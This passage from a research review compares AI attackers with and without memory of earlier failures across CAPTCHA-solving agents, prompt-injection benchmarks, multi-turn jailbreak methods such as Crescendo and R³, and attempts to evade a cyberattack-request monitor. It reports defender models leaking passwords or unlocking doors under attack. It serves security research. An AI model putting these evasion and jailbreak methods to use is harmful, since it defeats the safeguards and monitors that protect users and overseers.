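| Hole Counting | 0% | 0% | 0% (0 of 5) |
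| Relation Match | 0% | 0% | 40% (2 of 5) |
| Symbol Count | 3% | 8.7% | 0% (0 of 5) |
| Average | | 21.0% | 24.4% (11 of 45) |

The formula predicts 9.4 successes in 45 campaigns, and the solver with memory had 11. The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 45 runs from about 14% to 39%, so the data are consistent with a moderate benefit from memory, no effect, or some harm. The evidence for any single type is weaker, because one more or one fewer success changes its rate by 20 percentage points.

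All of the gain came from CAPTCHA types that GPT-5 had never solved when given a single attempt. On those four types, the solver with memory succeeded in 5 of 20 campaigns, where the formula predicted none. On the other five, it succeeded in 6 of 25, fewer than the 9.4 predicted. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because any success beats a prediction of zero. The improvement on Rotation Match is the most believable, because worked examples had also raised GPT-5's success on that type from zero.

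Wang and colleagues conclude that memory can help in borderline cases but does not change which puzzle types are hard. They attribute the remaining failures to poor *grounding*, meaning that the model cannot reliably connect its descriptions to exact positions and objects in the picture. In one Place Dot puzzle from the experiment with worked examples, GPT-5 described tracing the path correctly and then clicked more than 700 pixels from its end. In a Dice Count puzzle, it stated the rule correctly but answered 92 when the total was 69.

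The feedback helps little with errors like these. After a fail, the solver doesn't learn how far off its click was or in which direction, and the next puzzle has different positions and different dice. It can reuse a better method or a corrected reading of the instructions, but not the answer to the failed puzzle. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who can retry the same puzzle or who receives a score for near misses.

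The comparison also lacks a control group. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they compared measured campaigns with a calculation rather than with real campaigns without memory. A matched-budget comparison would have run attackers with and without memory on the same sequence of puzzles, with enough campaigns to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

### Newer models and interaction checks

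Later research confirms that AI can solve the easy CAPTCHA types. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every animal-selection puzzle they tried, and that leading models reached 80–90% on Bingo, in which the solver swaps two squares to complete a line. On the team's own 27 new puzzle families, leading AI agents had single-digit success rates on the first try. In logs of an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash, the older puzzle types that took more steps had slightly higher success rates, but on the new puzzles the number of steps had almost no relation to success.

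The evidence on hard types is less favourable to Wang and colleagues. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models as agents that click and drag on a web page. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% over ten puzzle types when only the final answer counted. It scored about 98% on aligning a slider and on fitting a jigsaw piece, which both require precise positioning. Clicking icons in order, the closest match to Click Order, was its weakest type at 55.5%, and no other model exceeded 32.5% on it. An attacker using the best model would still solve more than half of these puzzles on a single attempt. However, the puzzles differ from those in the earlier study, so the scores do not directly show how much the models have improved.

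Success fell sharply when the benchmark also checked how the agent had reached its answer, such as whether it had made a plausible series of drags and clicks. On the eight CAPTCHA types that support this check, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 88.0% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best under the check, with 45.0%, down from 71.3%. An offline test that marks only the answer, like the one by Wang and colleagues, can therefore greatly overstate success against a service that also checks behaviour. The benchmark uses its own simplified rules, so a commercial detector may be stricter or more lenient.

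Such checks also make a failure harder to interpret. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 90 puzzles from this benchmark that MobileAgent, an existing agent framework, attempted with GPT-5.5. In 13 cases, the agent submitted a correct answer but the behaviour check rejected it, and the agent never passed. A solver that receives only a fail cannot tell whether its answer or its movement was at fault, so it may abandon a correct answer.

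### Agents with a larger retry budget

The same paper contains the clearest later test of a retry cap. Its system, SolveBind, keeps a record of evidence and failed ideas during a task. The normal settings allow one correction and one refresh of the puzzle. With GPT-5.5, the system solved 185 of 225 puzzles under these caps. Removing the caps, so that it could keep trying until a 20-minute timeout, raised the total to 188. Average time per puzzle rose from 112 to 417 seconds, which added about 19 hours of running time over the whole set, and token use rose by a factor of 2.4.

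This result agrees with the earlier finding that hard puzzles stay hard for a solver that remembers its failures. However, it does not isolate the effect of memory, because the system kept its record in both conditions, and the gain of only three puzzles could be due to chance. How the system used its evidence had a larger effect. Successes fell from 185 to 161 when the model could override actions that the evidence supported, even though it could still read the same evidence.

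A solver can waste its retries even when it has a history to consult, as recorded failures of other agents show. One agent started every drag of a slider in the wrong place. Over 15 steps it varied the end point but not the starting point, and it never submitted an answer. Another agent correctly diagnosed why its action had failed and then repeated it.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaAgent*, tested a different agent design on the Open CaptchaWorld puzzles. Their agent writes a structured inventory of the objects in a picture before choosing an action. It keeps short notes during a puzzle, deletes them when the next one begins, and may make up to 20 browser interactions per puzzle. An interaction can be a single click, so this budget is not the same as 20 submitted answers. With three models, all from 2025, the agent passed 46–47% of puzzles, compared with 20–25% for a standard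 browser agent using the same models. Its recurrent failures included Dice Count, Place Dot and Click Order, which supports the earlier list of hard types for models of that generation. Sun and colleagues did not test the agent without its notes, so the effect of memory is again unknown.

### Solvers built for the task

Wang and colleagues expected their tests of plain models to set a limit on what agents built from those models could do, but purpose-built solvers cast doubt on this. In *VIPER Strike*, Qi, He and colleagues combined a component that locates objects with a language model that reasons about them, and achieved success rates of up to 93.2% on visual-reasoning puzzles from six CAPTCHA providers. Wang and colleagues drew their Relation Match puzzles from this research, and their best plain model solved only 16.7% of them. The two tests present the puzzles differently, which may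 explain part of the gap, but a plain model's low score is still a poor guide to how well a specialised solver will do.

In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues also tested a solver on puzzles in live use. The solver, called Halligan, treats each puzzle as a search for the arrangement or selection that best satisfies the instruction. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 test puzzles of 26 types. It then worked for 30 days inside services where people solve CAPTCHAs for pay, and solved an average of 70.6% of the unfamiliar puzzles it received there. This set-up differs from an attack in which the solver visits each website itself, but it shows that the solver can also succeed outside stored test sets.

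Memory can also outlast a campaign. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) describes a solver with a fast image classifier and a slower vision-language model that takes over when the classifier is unsure or does not know the object. The classifier then trains on the slower model's answers. After training on ten pictures of taxis, about as many as two puzzles supply, the classifier went from recognising no taxis to recognising 96% of those in a small held-out set. For boats, which vary more in appearance, it reached only about 48%. Unlike GPT-5 in the session-memory experiment, this solver learns from labelled pictures instead of a pass/fail bit, and it keeps what it has learned for every later puzzle.

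## What happens in tests of AI agents when the attacker remembers, and when the defender does?

The CAPTCHA solver learned only that it had failed, and its evaluators compared it with a calculation instead of a control group. Attackers in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues can read the target's full reply to every earlier attempt, and in one experiment the team withheld that history to measure its effect. With 15 attempts each, attackers with the history won 13 of 36 campaigns and attackers without it won none. Another experiment gave the defender a memory too, which made the attackers less successful.

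### The scenarios and the models

In each of the benchmark's 21 scenarios, an AI model does a routine job while an attacker tries to make it do something its instructions forbid. One defender reviews software and should reject code with a known flaw. Another controls a smart home and should not unlock the front door. A third decides whether a conference accepts a paper, and the attacker wants it to accept one with scores below the threshold. Eleven scenarios involve instructions hidden in material such as an email or an invoice, and six involve leaking confidential data.

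Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all served as both attacker and defender. Each model attacked all three, including itself, which gives nine pairings. There were five campaigns per pairing in each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945.

At the start of a campaign, the attacking model receives its goal and writes an input. A program places that input in the scenario's template and sends it to the defender in a fresh session. The defender must answer in a fixed format with named fields, such as "verdict" or "actions executed", and a second program checks those fields for the unsafe result. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the defender's reply and the checking program's output, then writes its next input. The campaign ends at the first success or after 15 attempts.

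Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a post about a competition on the same scenarios, defends this one-sided arrangement as realistic, arguing that an attacker can keep refining its approach while an agent does not remember the last person who tried. That is true of a model that starts every session afresh, though the company running it may still keep logs.

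One scenario uses "session memory" in a different sense. The defender is a coding assistant whose instructions contain a password from a previous user's session, and the attacker tries to get it. The stored text is the same at every attempt, so the defender has no record of earlier attacks.

All the scenarios run in text. The smart-home model writes that it has unlocked a door, but there is no real lock, nor any safeguard outside the model that might have stopped the action. The results therefore measure the model's decisions, not the security of a complete product.

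The researchers also selected the scenarios. They ran candidates with a strong attacker against a weak defender, then the reverse, and kept those in which the outcome depended on the models' ability. They also selected for difficulty and for the number of attempts a success took. Choosing scenarios in which attackers rarely succeed at once lowers the first-attempt success rate and leaves more room for later attempts to add successes.

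At least one decision worked in the opposite direction. An early scenario let attackers find a hidden salary range by using each reply to halve the remaining possibilities. The organisers removed and rebuilt it because it measured persistence more than capability. An attacker without memory cannot search this way, so keeping the scenario would probably have made memory look more valuable.

### What counts as a success

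The checking program tests for a specific outcome and does not judge the defender's prose. In the smart-home scenario, for example, an unlocking action counts only if the defender lists it as executed, not as awaiting confirmation. The program misses cases where the defender endorses an unsafe action in prose but doesn't enter it in the right field, so it tends to understate how often attacks succeed.

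A looser check errs in the other direction by counting failed attacks as successes, and attackers that receive the checker's output can exploit this. In a customer-support scenario, the goal was to spread a referral code to other customers. Attackers instead passed the code off as their own reference number, which the support agent then repeated to them. A simple search for the code gave success rates of up to 67%, but the code didn't reach another customer in any of the 30 apparent wins. In the smart-home scenario, some attackers also got the defender to list an "unlock" action on a harmless device such as a door chime, and only 2 of 45 campaigns ended with the front door unlocked.

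The researchers found these cases by reading every apparent win. The overall success rate depends noticeably on where they draw the line:

| Scoring rule | Success across the three defenders, by campaign | All 945 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden text or action appears anywhere | 8.3–19.0% | 12.8% |
| Rule used for the main results | 7.9–16.8% | 11.4% |
| The unsafe result appears in the correct field or reaches a third party | 5.4–14.0% | 8.3% |
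| As above, and the defender explicitly endorses it | 4.8–12.4% | 7.4% |

Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives the first of these ranges, so two accurate quotations from the same study can give different numbers. Every row covers the same campaigns. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest defender under the loosest rule and the two strictest. The comparison between Opus and GPT-5.4 is less stable, with GPT-5.4 almost three percentage points behind Opus under the loosest rule but level with it at 5.4% under the third.

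### Success by number of attempts

Attackers succeeded in 3 of the 945 campaigns on the first attempt and in 108 by the fifteenth. The last column of the table gives h from the general retry formula, the average chance of success per attempt in campaigns that were still running.

| Cutoff | Successful campaigns | ASR by campaign | Success per attempt since the previous cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 3 | 0.32% | 0.3% |
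| 3 attempts | 35 | 3.70% | 1.7% |
| 5 attempts | 48 | 5.08% | 0.7% |
| 10 attempts | 85 | 8.99% | 0.8% |
| 15 attempts | 108 | 11.43% | 0.5% |

In a test with only one attempt, these defenders would have seemed almost perfectly secure. Retrying alone also raises success, so the growth from 0.32% to 11.43% does not by itself show that memory helped. With p = 3/945, the basic retry formula gives a success rate of 1 − (1 − 0.0032)^15, or about 4.7%, after 15 independent attempts, which is less than half the observed rate.

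That comparison is weak because it depends on only three successes. The 95% confidence interval for the first-attempt success rate runs from about 0.11% to 0.93%. Compounded over 15 attempts, that range becomes about 1.6% to 13%, which includes the observed 11.43%. The first-attempt data therefore cannot rule out that the attackers gained only from retrying.

The timing of the successes is better evidence, because only three of the 35 successes within the first three attempts came on the first. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the 35 would have divided almost evenly, with about 12 on the first attempt. If some scenarios were easier than others, the first attempt would have had even more, because the attacker would have succeeded in the easiest scenarios first. The second and third attempts were therefore clearly more effective than the first.

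Memory is one explanation. Another is that an attacker expecting 15 attempts may use the first to explore, and would have written a stronger attack if it had only one. The data cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers obtained the one-attempt figure by cutting longer campaigns off after the first attempt, not by running attackers with a budget of one. The 945 campaigns are also not fully independent, because each scenario accounts for 45 of them and one weakness can produce a cluster of early wins.

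The success rate per attempt fell again after the third attempt, but the campaigns still running were increasingly the difficult ones. The last five attempts still added 23 successes, so a larger retry budget would probably have added more.

### The same number of attempts with and without history

The history control compares conditions with matched budgets. Opus and GPT-5.4 each attacked both models in three scenarios: the code review, the stored password and the smart home. Each combination had three campaigns of up to 15 attempts, making 36 campaigns in each condition.

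Attackers in the first condition saw the earlier exchanges as usual and won 13 campaigns (36%). In the second condition, the program started a new attacker process for each attempt and gave it the instructions for a first attempt. These memoryless attackers failed in all 540 attempts.

If history made no difference, the chance of all 13 successes falling in the condition with history would be about 1 in 30,000. That figure is somewhat less reliable because the tests reused the same scenarios and models, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to luck. The size of the difference is much less certain. The 95% interval for the success rate with history (13 of 36) is about 22% to 52%, and the result without history (0 of 36) is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

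A transcript from the password scenario shows how remembering earlier attempts can help an attacker. The attacker first asked for the previous user's database settings, and Opus refused because they belonged to another session. On the second attempt, the attacker asked instead for help testing a piece of software. Opus again said it could not share credentials, but included the real password in an example it wrote. The attacker had learned from the refusal which kind of request to avoid. Without memory of the refusal, it would have had no reason to abandon the direct approach.

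Attackers with history saw their own earlier inputs, the defender's replies and the checking program's output. The memoryless attackers in the control lost all three together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Jain and colleagues propose a further condition in which the attacker keeps only the first exchange, which would help to distinguish the effect of learning from replies from the effects of repeated sampling and self-criticism.

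The memoryless attacker may also have been a weak opponent. A model that starts 15 times from the same instructions is likely to write similar openings, so its 15 attempts may contain far fewer distinct ideas. An attacker told to pick an approach at random each time would also be memoryless but might do better. Some of the measured benefit of history could therefore come from not repeating a failed idea.

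Opus 4.6 produced most of the successes as the attacker. In the main set of campaigns on these scenarios, scored under the stricter third rule, it won 15 of 30 and GPT-5.4 won 3 of 30, so the result is mostly evidence that Opus 4.6 could use its history. The three scenarios were also among those with the highest success rates. Under the same strict rule, no attacker won any campaign in seven of the other scenarios, and history had no visible benefit there.

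Some attacks can succeed without memory. The trained attacker in *CoER* lost only about a quarter of its successes when it had no history or feedback.

### When the defender remembers too

A defender that remembers earlier requests might recognise a repeated one and refuse it. But a long conversation can make an unusual request seem normal, so it is not obvious in advance which effect is stronger.

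In these experiments, defender memory means that the model keeps the whole exchange in its context during a campaign. It does not mean that a surrounding system counts failures or blocks accounts. A small test compared both kinds of defender on the same three scenarios, using the stricter scoring:

| | Fresh-session defender | Defender that keeps the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker with history | 18 of 60 (30%) | 7 of 36 (19%) |
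| Attacker without history | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The top row isolates the effect of the defender's memory, because the attacker is the same in both cells. The drop from 30% to 19% is in the expected direction, but with so few campaigns it could easily be due to chance. The bottom row can't show whether the defender's memory helps, because the attacker never wins even when the defender has no memory. Comparing the top-left cell with the bottom-right one changes both the attacker and the defender, so it can't separate their effects.

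The effect of a defender's memory may also differ by scenario. When Opus was both attacker and defender, memory appeared to protect the code reviewer, which lost three of five campaigns without it and none of three with it. In the password scenario, the defender lost four of five campaigns without memory and all three with it. Jain and colleagues suggest that the accumulated conversation reinforced the manipulation. Three campaigns are far too few to establish that, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that more context always helps a defender.

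A larger test varied the defender's memory and the instructions given to the attacking model. An attacker instructed to expect a target without memory may do poorly against one that remembers, for instance by contradicting a story it told two messages earlier. A defender with memory could then look strong only because the attacker had the wrong instructions.

The test had four combinations of memory and instructions, with 54 campaigns in each. Attackers won 31 campaigns in the standard arrangement, in which the defender starts afresh, and 17, 8 and 2 in the other three. Even the smallest drop, from 31 to 17, is larger than chance would usually produce, so giving the defender a memory without changing the attacker's instructions reduced the attackers' success substantially.

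A comparison isolates the effect of the defender's memory only if the instructions are the same with and without it. If the defender gains a memory and the attacker also receives new instructions, the difference from the standard arrangement combines two effects. That difference may still help show how a particular attacker performs against a particular product, but it doesn't measure the value of the defender's memory.

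These results qualify the benchmark's main figures. The 11.43% applies to a defender that keeps no memory between attempts, and a chatbot attacked within one long conversation would often resist better. But an attacker can usually avoid that memory by opening a new chat, unless something outside the model links the sessions.

### Replaying successful attacks

After a successful campaign, the evaluators have a complete list of the attacker's inputs. They can resend those inputs in the same order without an attacking model. This replay tests whether an attack, once found, works without the attacker's memory.

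When replayed against the original target model, the successful sequences worked 67.2% of the time. Memory therefore matters mainly during the search for a sequence that works. Afterwards, the attacker or anyone else who obtains the sequence can save it and reuse it without further learning.

About a third of the replays failed even though the text was identical. The team had chosen these sequences because they had worked once, and some had probably worked by luck. A single failed replay therefore doesn't show that the developer has fixed the weakness.

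The replayed sequences succeeded only 11.8% of the time against other models. This rate can't be compared with the 11.4% average for live campaigns, because replays cover only scenarios in which some attack had already succeeded, while the live average also includes scenarios in which every attack failed.

In another set of replays, attacks written for one model rarely worked on the others. The researchers tried 48 winning attacks on the two models that each had not been written for. The attacks succeeded in 25 of 244 tries (10.2%), and none of the 46 in the final analysis beat all three models. That rate is probably too high, because 15 of the original 48 were wins only under the loose scoring rule.

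A list of saved attacks is therefore useful for checking whether an update has fixed a known weakness in the same model, but it is a poor way to compare that model with another. For example, GPT-5.4 would look very secure if tested only with attacks found on Opus, since none of those worked against it in the 244 replays, yet live attackers still found ways to beat it.

Saved attacks sometimes transfer much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Attacks found on the more robust models later worked on others at rates of 44–81%, while those found on weak models rarely transferred. None of the 95 published attacks that had succeeded on the open-weight model Qwen worked on any closed model. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*,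 a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the same one-way pattern.

The smaller benchmark does not show that pattern clearly. Gemini was its weakest defender, yet attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 never worked on it, and those that had beaten Opus worked only 14.8% of the time. The competition had many more people and attempts, so its participants may have been better able to find general weaknesses. They could also adapt an attack from one model to another, which Dziemian and colleagues say may have inflated the competition's transfer rates.

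Lambda reports that about 9% of the winning attacks in its competition had a nearly identical counterpart that failed, often differing by one word. Lambda attributes the different outcomes to that word. But if replaying the same text can also change the result, some of those pairs may have had different outcomes only by chance. Sending both versions many times would show which wording changes affect the success rate.

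### Differences between defenders and between attackers

An average over 21 scenarios hides large differences between models, whose ranking changes with the scenario. The researchers reran some scenarios with 60 campaigns per defender. The password attack beat Opus in 38 campaigns, GPT-5.4 in 14 and Gemini in 12. In the conference scenario, Gemini wrongly accepted the paper in 47 campaigns, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none.

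The main experiment has only five campaigns for each pairing and scenario, or 15 per defender when the attackers are combined. That is too few to reliably distinguish two wins from none. The password and conference results held up in larger samples, but most of the smaller gaps between models have not been tested with more campaigns.

The outcome also depends on which model attacks. Under the strict scoring, Opus won at least one campaign in 12 scenarios, Gemini in eight and GPT-5.4 in two. A low score may mean that the model lacks skill, or that its safety training makes it reluctant to attack. A human attacker, or a model without that training, might find weaknesses that none of the three looked for.

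Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they ran three times as many campaigns. The best attacker might have found some of the additional inputs with the extra campaigns, so the comparison doesn't show how much the variety of attackers contributed.

The program around the model affects an attacker's success even when the model stays the same. In the open competition, teams built attackers and defenders on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Against the organisers' standard defender, the submitted attackers succeeded in between 9.5% and 50.0% of campaigns. Each attacker ran only 42 campaigns, too few to separate teams with similar success rates, but the best and worst clearly differed.

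Some of these programs relied on prepared lists of techniques, while others chose their next step based on the defender's reply. When the organisers replaced the public scenarios with unseen ones, several programs that used prepared lists fell in the rankings and several that responded to the defender rose. One attacker that kept a compressed record of its failures rose from 13th to third. The second-placed attacker, which sorted scenarios into types and drew on a broad set of strategies, kept its position. The changes in ranking support the history control, although the teams differed in many other ways.

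In six scenarios, adding one paragraph about provenance (where a piece of information comes from) to the defender's instructions reduced successful attacks from 110 to 70 out of 270. The effect was much larger on some tasks than on others. The attackers kept their memory and their 15 attempts, so a score from this benchmark describes a model together with its instructions.

Developers have since replaced all three main models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust at that point on an external prompt-injection benchmark. The older models' particular weaknesses may therefore have disappeared, and newer attackers may use their history better than Opus 4.6 did.

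## Why do some studies find that memory adds little?

In the control experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers with 15 attempts each won 13 of 36 campaigns when they could read their earlier attempts and none when they could not. Researchers at Google DeepMind made a similar comparison with 10 attempts and found the opposite. Their attacker did worse with a record of its failures than it would have by starting afresh every time. The budgets are close enough that the number of attempts alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

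### Ten adaptive attempts and ten fresh starts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. To test it, the researchers had an attacking model rewrite harmful requests. An attempt succeeded only if the monitor did not flag it and a grading model judged the target's answer harmful.

The attacker had up to ten attempts at each request. Before each new attempt, it received its history, including whether each earlier attempt had got past the monitor and whether it had drawn a harmful answer. The team ran 20 separate campaigns for each of 100 requests.

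The team did not need to run a second set of attackers without memory. An attacker has no history at its first attempt, so the 20 first attempts at a request show what a memoryless attacker would do. If M of the N = 20 first attempts succeeded, the estimated success rate per attempt is M/N, and the basic retry formula gives the chance of success within T independent repetitions:

1 − (1 − M/N)^T

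With four successes in 20, for example, ten repetitions would produce at least one success 89% of the time. Kramár and colleagues added up the formula's predictions over the 100 requests, and did the same for the share of the 20 real campaigns that had succeeded by attempt T. The formula gave the higher total at every budget from two attempts to ten.

The calculation is fair to the adaptive attacker. It handles each request separately, so differences in difficulty do not inflate the memoryless result. Putting observed rates into the formula also tends to understate what repetition can achieve, yet repetition still did better.

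If the attacker had ignored its history, each new attempt at a request would have had the same chance of success as the first, and the two totals would have been about equal. The history therefore seems to have made later attempts worse. One plausible reason is that a model shown a failed attempt tends to revise it, while a model starting fresh can produce a better, unrelated idea. Kramár and colleagues did not test this explanation.

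The researchers tried to improve the adaptive attacker. AlphaEvolve, an automated system for improving programs and prompts, found instructions that raised success on a single attempt from 20% to 26%, but independent fresh attempts still did better than the adaptive attacker at every budget. They then showed the attacker randomly chosen successes and failures from other campaigns. This put the adaptive attacker ahead, but by a margin they call negligible, and the examples came from attempts outside the campaign's budget. For their main results, they dropped the adaptive procedure and used one attempt per request.

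The adaptive procedure was modelled on PAIR, an earlier method in which one language model refines attacks on another. Kramár and colleagues point out that their result does not contradict the PAIR research, which never compared PAIR with independent repetition.

### Repeated sampling as an explanation

In a *multi-turn jailbreak*, the attacker sends several messages in one conversation, which the target keeps in its context. In *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that repeated sampling may account for much of the apparent advantage over single-message attacks, which is usually explained by gradual persuasion. Each further message gives the attacker another chance at a harmful answer, so a multi-turn attacker could succeed more often than a single-message attacker without persuading the target of anything.

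The argument is strongest against comparisons with unequal budgets. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% in one turn and 86% in five, and attributes the improvement to adaptation and to wearing down the target's defences. But if every request were equally hard, five independent tries at 35% would succeed 1 − 0.65^5 = 88% of the time. If the attack always worked on 35% of requests and never on the rest, five tries would still succeed only 35% of the time. Resampling could therefore explain all, some or none of the improvement, and the two published rates are not enough to determine how much.

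*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it compares five published multi-turn attacks under the same limits. Each attack ran first with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with at most ten exchanges and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the success rate of X-Teaming, which restarts with new strategies, fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. Crescendo, which escalates gradually within a conversation, succeeded 24.1% of the time with the large budget and 24.8% with the small one. A large search thus explains much of the reported success of some multi-turn attacks but little of others'.

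Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs to plan varied strategies. One attacker repeated Crescendo's fixed strategy, so its conversations varied only because of the model's randomness. The other used X-Teaming's message generator and a different planned strategy for each run. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and repeating it eventually worked about as well as varying the strategy.

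Memory seems to help more within a conversation. When Zhang and colleagues compared five attacks using the same budgets and judges, Crescendo and X-Teaming did best. Both write each message in light of the conversation so far, while the other three write their messages in advance. Replacing Crescendo's message generator with those from other attacks substantially lowered its success. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using the target's replies may explain the advantage, although the generators also differ in other ways.

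### "Reject, Remember, Retry"

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) responds to the resampling argument. Its attack, R³, gives the attacker and the target different memories. The attacking program supplies the target's conversation history, so it can leave out exchanges that went badly and keep a record of refusals that the target no longer has.

After each reply, an evaluating model gives a risk score from 0 to 100, judges whether the attack has succeeded and explains why. If the score is no higher than the best so far, the program removes the exchange from the target's conversation. Another model updates a short summary of what the attacker tried, why it failed and what it could still try, and the attacker uses that summary to write its next message. The program can remove up to ten exchanges per run.

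Of the three rival attacks in the study, GOAT and ActorAttack leave refusals in the target's context. Crescendo removes them but does not tell the attacker why those attempts failed.

Every method could send at most 20 messages per run, including rejected ones. Novikova and colleagues report ASR@1, the share of tasks on which a single run succeeds, and ASR@5, the share on which at least one of five independent runs succeeds. If each message counts as an attempt, ASR@5 measures success within a budget of 100 attempts, with the attacker's memory wiped after every 20.

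On 90 tasks from HarmBench with GPT-4o as the target, R³ with the larger of two attacker models succeeded on 24.4% of tasks in one run and 42.2% in five. The best rival reached 15.6% in five runs. One run of R³ also beat five runs of every rival on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. (The paper's discussion puts the total at four of the six targets, but its results show three.) Extra sampling cannot explain these leads, because R³ used a fifth of the budget. Fresh starts still helped R³, since four more runs raised its success rate on GPT-4o by 18 percentage points.

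The rival attacks may have been unusually weak in this test. Crescendo with the larger attacker model succeeded on 6.7% of the HarmBench tasks against GPT-4o, even with five runs. Zhang and colleagues measured 67.3% for Crescendo against GPT-4o with at most ten exchanges, and required three judges to agree on each success. The judges and the selection of tasks differed, but the gap is so large that the lead over rival attacks is poor evidence for the value of memory.

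The comparison of R³ with altered versions of itself is more useful. Each version had the same budget per run. The success rates are averages over two sets of tests, one against GPT-4o on HarmBench and one against Llama 3 8B on a separate list of 15 tasks.

| What the attacker keeps | Target's context after a rejection | ASR@5 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary, including reasons for failure | Exchange removed | 51.1% | 6,092 |
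| Conversation, plus the evaluator's explanation of each rejection | Exchange removed | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| Conversation without the rejected exchanges | Exchange removed | 36.1% | 7,570 |
| Short summary, including reasons for failure | Nothing removed | 35.6% | 6,201 |

Novikova and colleagues write that versions with identical retry budgets differ by 20 points depending on what the attacker remembers, but the averages differ by 15 points. That figure is imprecise because the list of 15 tasks counts for half of the average, so one more success on it raises the average by 3.3 points.

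They also conclude that rejecting a turn without remembering it is no better than not rejecting at all, but the table does not establish this. The third version rejects turns but forgets them, while the fourth remembers them but never rejects, so the two differ in both respects. A version with neither feature would show what each adds separately.

The experiment has another weakness as a reply to the resampling argument. After a rejection, the forgetful attacker writes another message from exactly the same conversation, and Novikova and colleagues suggest that it probably repeats similar prompts. Ten retries from one unpromising point are a weaker form of resampling than the fresh starts that Kramár and colleagues used. The results support remembering reasons over retrying from the same point, but they don't show whether memory beats starting again. Novikova and colleagues leave a comparison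 with independent single-message attacks at an equal budget to future work.

### Small attackers that beat larger ones

With the smaller attacker model, R³ still beat all three rivals on every target on HarmBench, even when the rivals used the larger model. Against GPT-4o mini, it succeeded on 36.7% of tasks in five runs, compared with 11.2% for the best rival using the larger model. On the list of 15 tasks, it beat the best rival using the larger model on three targets, tied on one and lost on two.

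The paper reports gains of up to 34 points over rival methods that use the larger attacker, but the largest gain is over the weakest rival. The comparison also changes the whole attack method, not only the memory. It shows that a good method can compensate for a weaker model. The attacker models date from February 2024 and the targets are also old, so the result may not hold for current models.

### Which explanations fit the results?

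*GPT-Red*, a report from OpenAI (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), compared independent attempts with attempts made one after another in a single context. The attacker was a model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. With the same number of queries to the target, the sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the budget. It could see the target's full sequence of actions, the probabilities of the target's words and the comments of judging models. It could also edit saved attacks and generate variations with code, so some of its lead may come from these tools.

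| Test | Attempts per campaign | What the attacker learns after a failure | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | 10 | Whether it passed the monitor and drew a harmful answer | Higher (calculated) | Lower |
| CAPTCHA test by Wang and colleagues | 3 | Pass or fail | 21.0% (calculated) | 24.4% |
| *CoER* | 3 | The agent's next action | 29.6% | 38.8% |
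| Jain and colleagues | 15 | Full reply and the checker's output | 0% | 36% |
| Novikova and colleagues | 20 in each of five runs | Reasons for rejection | 36.1% | 48.3–51.1% |
| Wallace and colleagues | Varied | Full record of actions, word probabilities and judges' comments | Lower | Higher |

Attackers gained least from memory in the two tests that gave them little feedback on failures. This fits the warning by Nasr and colleagues that a search with only a success-or-failure signal is close to random guessing. But the tests differ in too many other ways for the pattern to be conclusive, and the experiments that directly varied feedback found smaller effects. In *CoER*, hiding the agent's changed behaviour lowered the attacker's success rate by less than two percentage points.

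In another condition of that experiment, the researchers replaced the attacker's history with history from unrelated tasks. The attacker still succeeded in 36.0% of cases, only 2.8 points below the attacker with the correct history. Most of the apparent benefit of memory therefore did not depend on lessons about the task at hand. Part of it may come from seeing the agent's current work, which the memoryless attacker could not see either. Part may come from the instruction in the failure message to try a completely different approach, which an attacker can follow without understanding why it failed.

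More detailed feedback isn't always more useful. On HarmBench in R³, episodes whose score had risen above 20 were two to five times as likely to succeed later, but further increases added little. Episodes that reached a score of 80 or more without succeeding went on to succeed only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that peaked between 40 and 60. A turn had to beat the previous best score to stay in the conversation, so after a very high score the attacker used most of its remaining budget on turns that were rejected.

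The R³ results suggest that it helps an attacker to remember why earlier attempts failed. Adding the evaluator's explanations to the conversation raised the success rate from 36.1% to 48.3%. Replacing the conversation with a summary raised it by another 2.8 percentage points, too little to show that summaries work better, and used about 3% fewer tokens.

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) likewise reports that filtering out irrelevant strategies shortened the attacker's input without reducing its success. A summary can also mislead the attacker. In some failed R³ runs, the attacker kept changing the subject, and the summary recorded the new topic as the productive direction, at the expense of the original goal.

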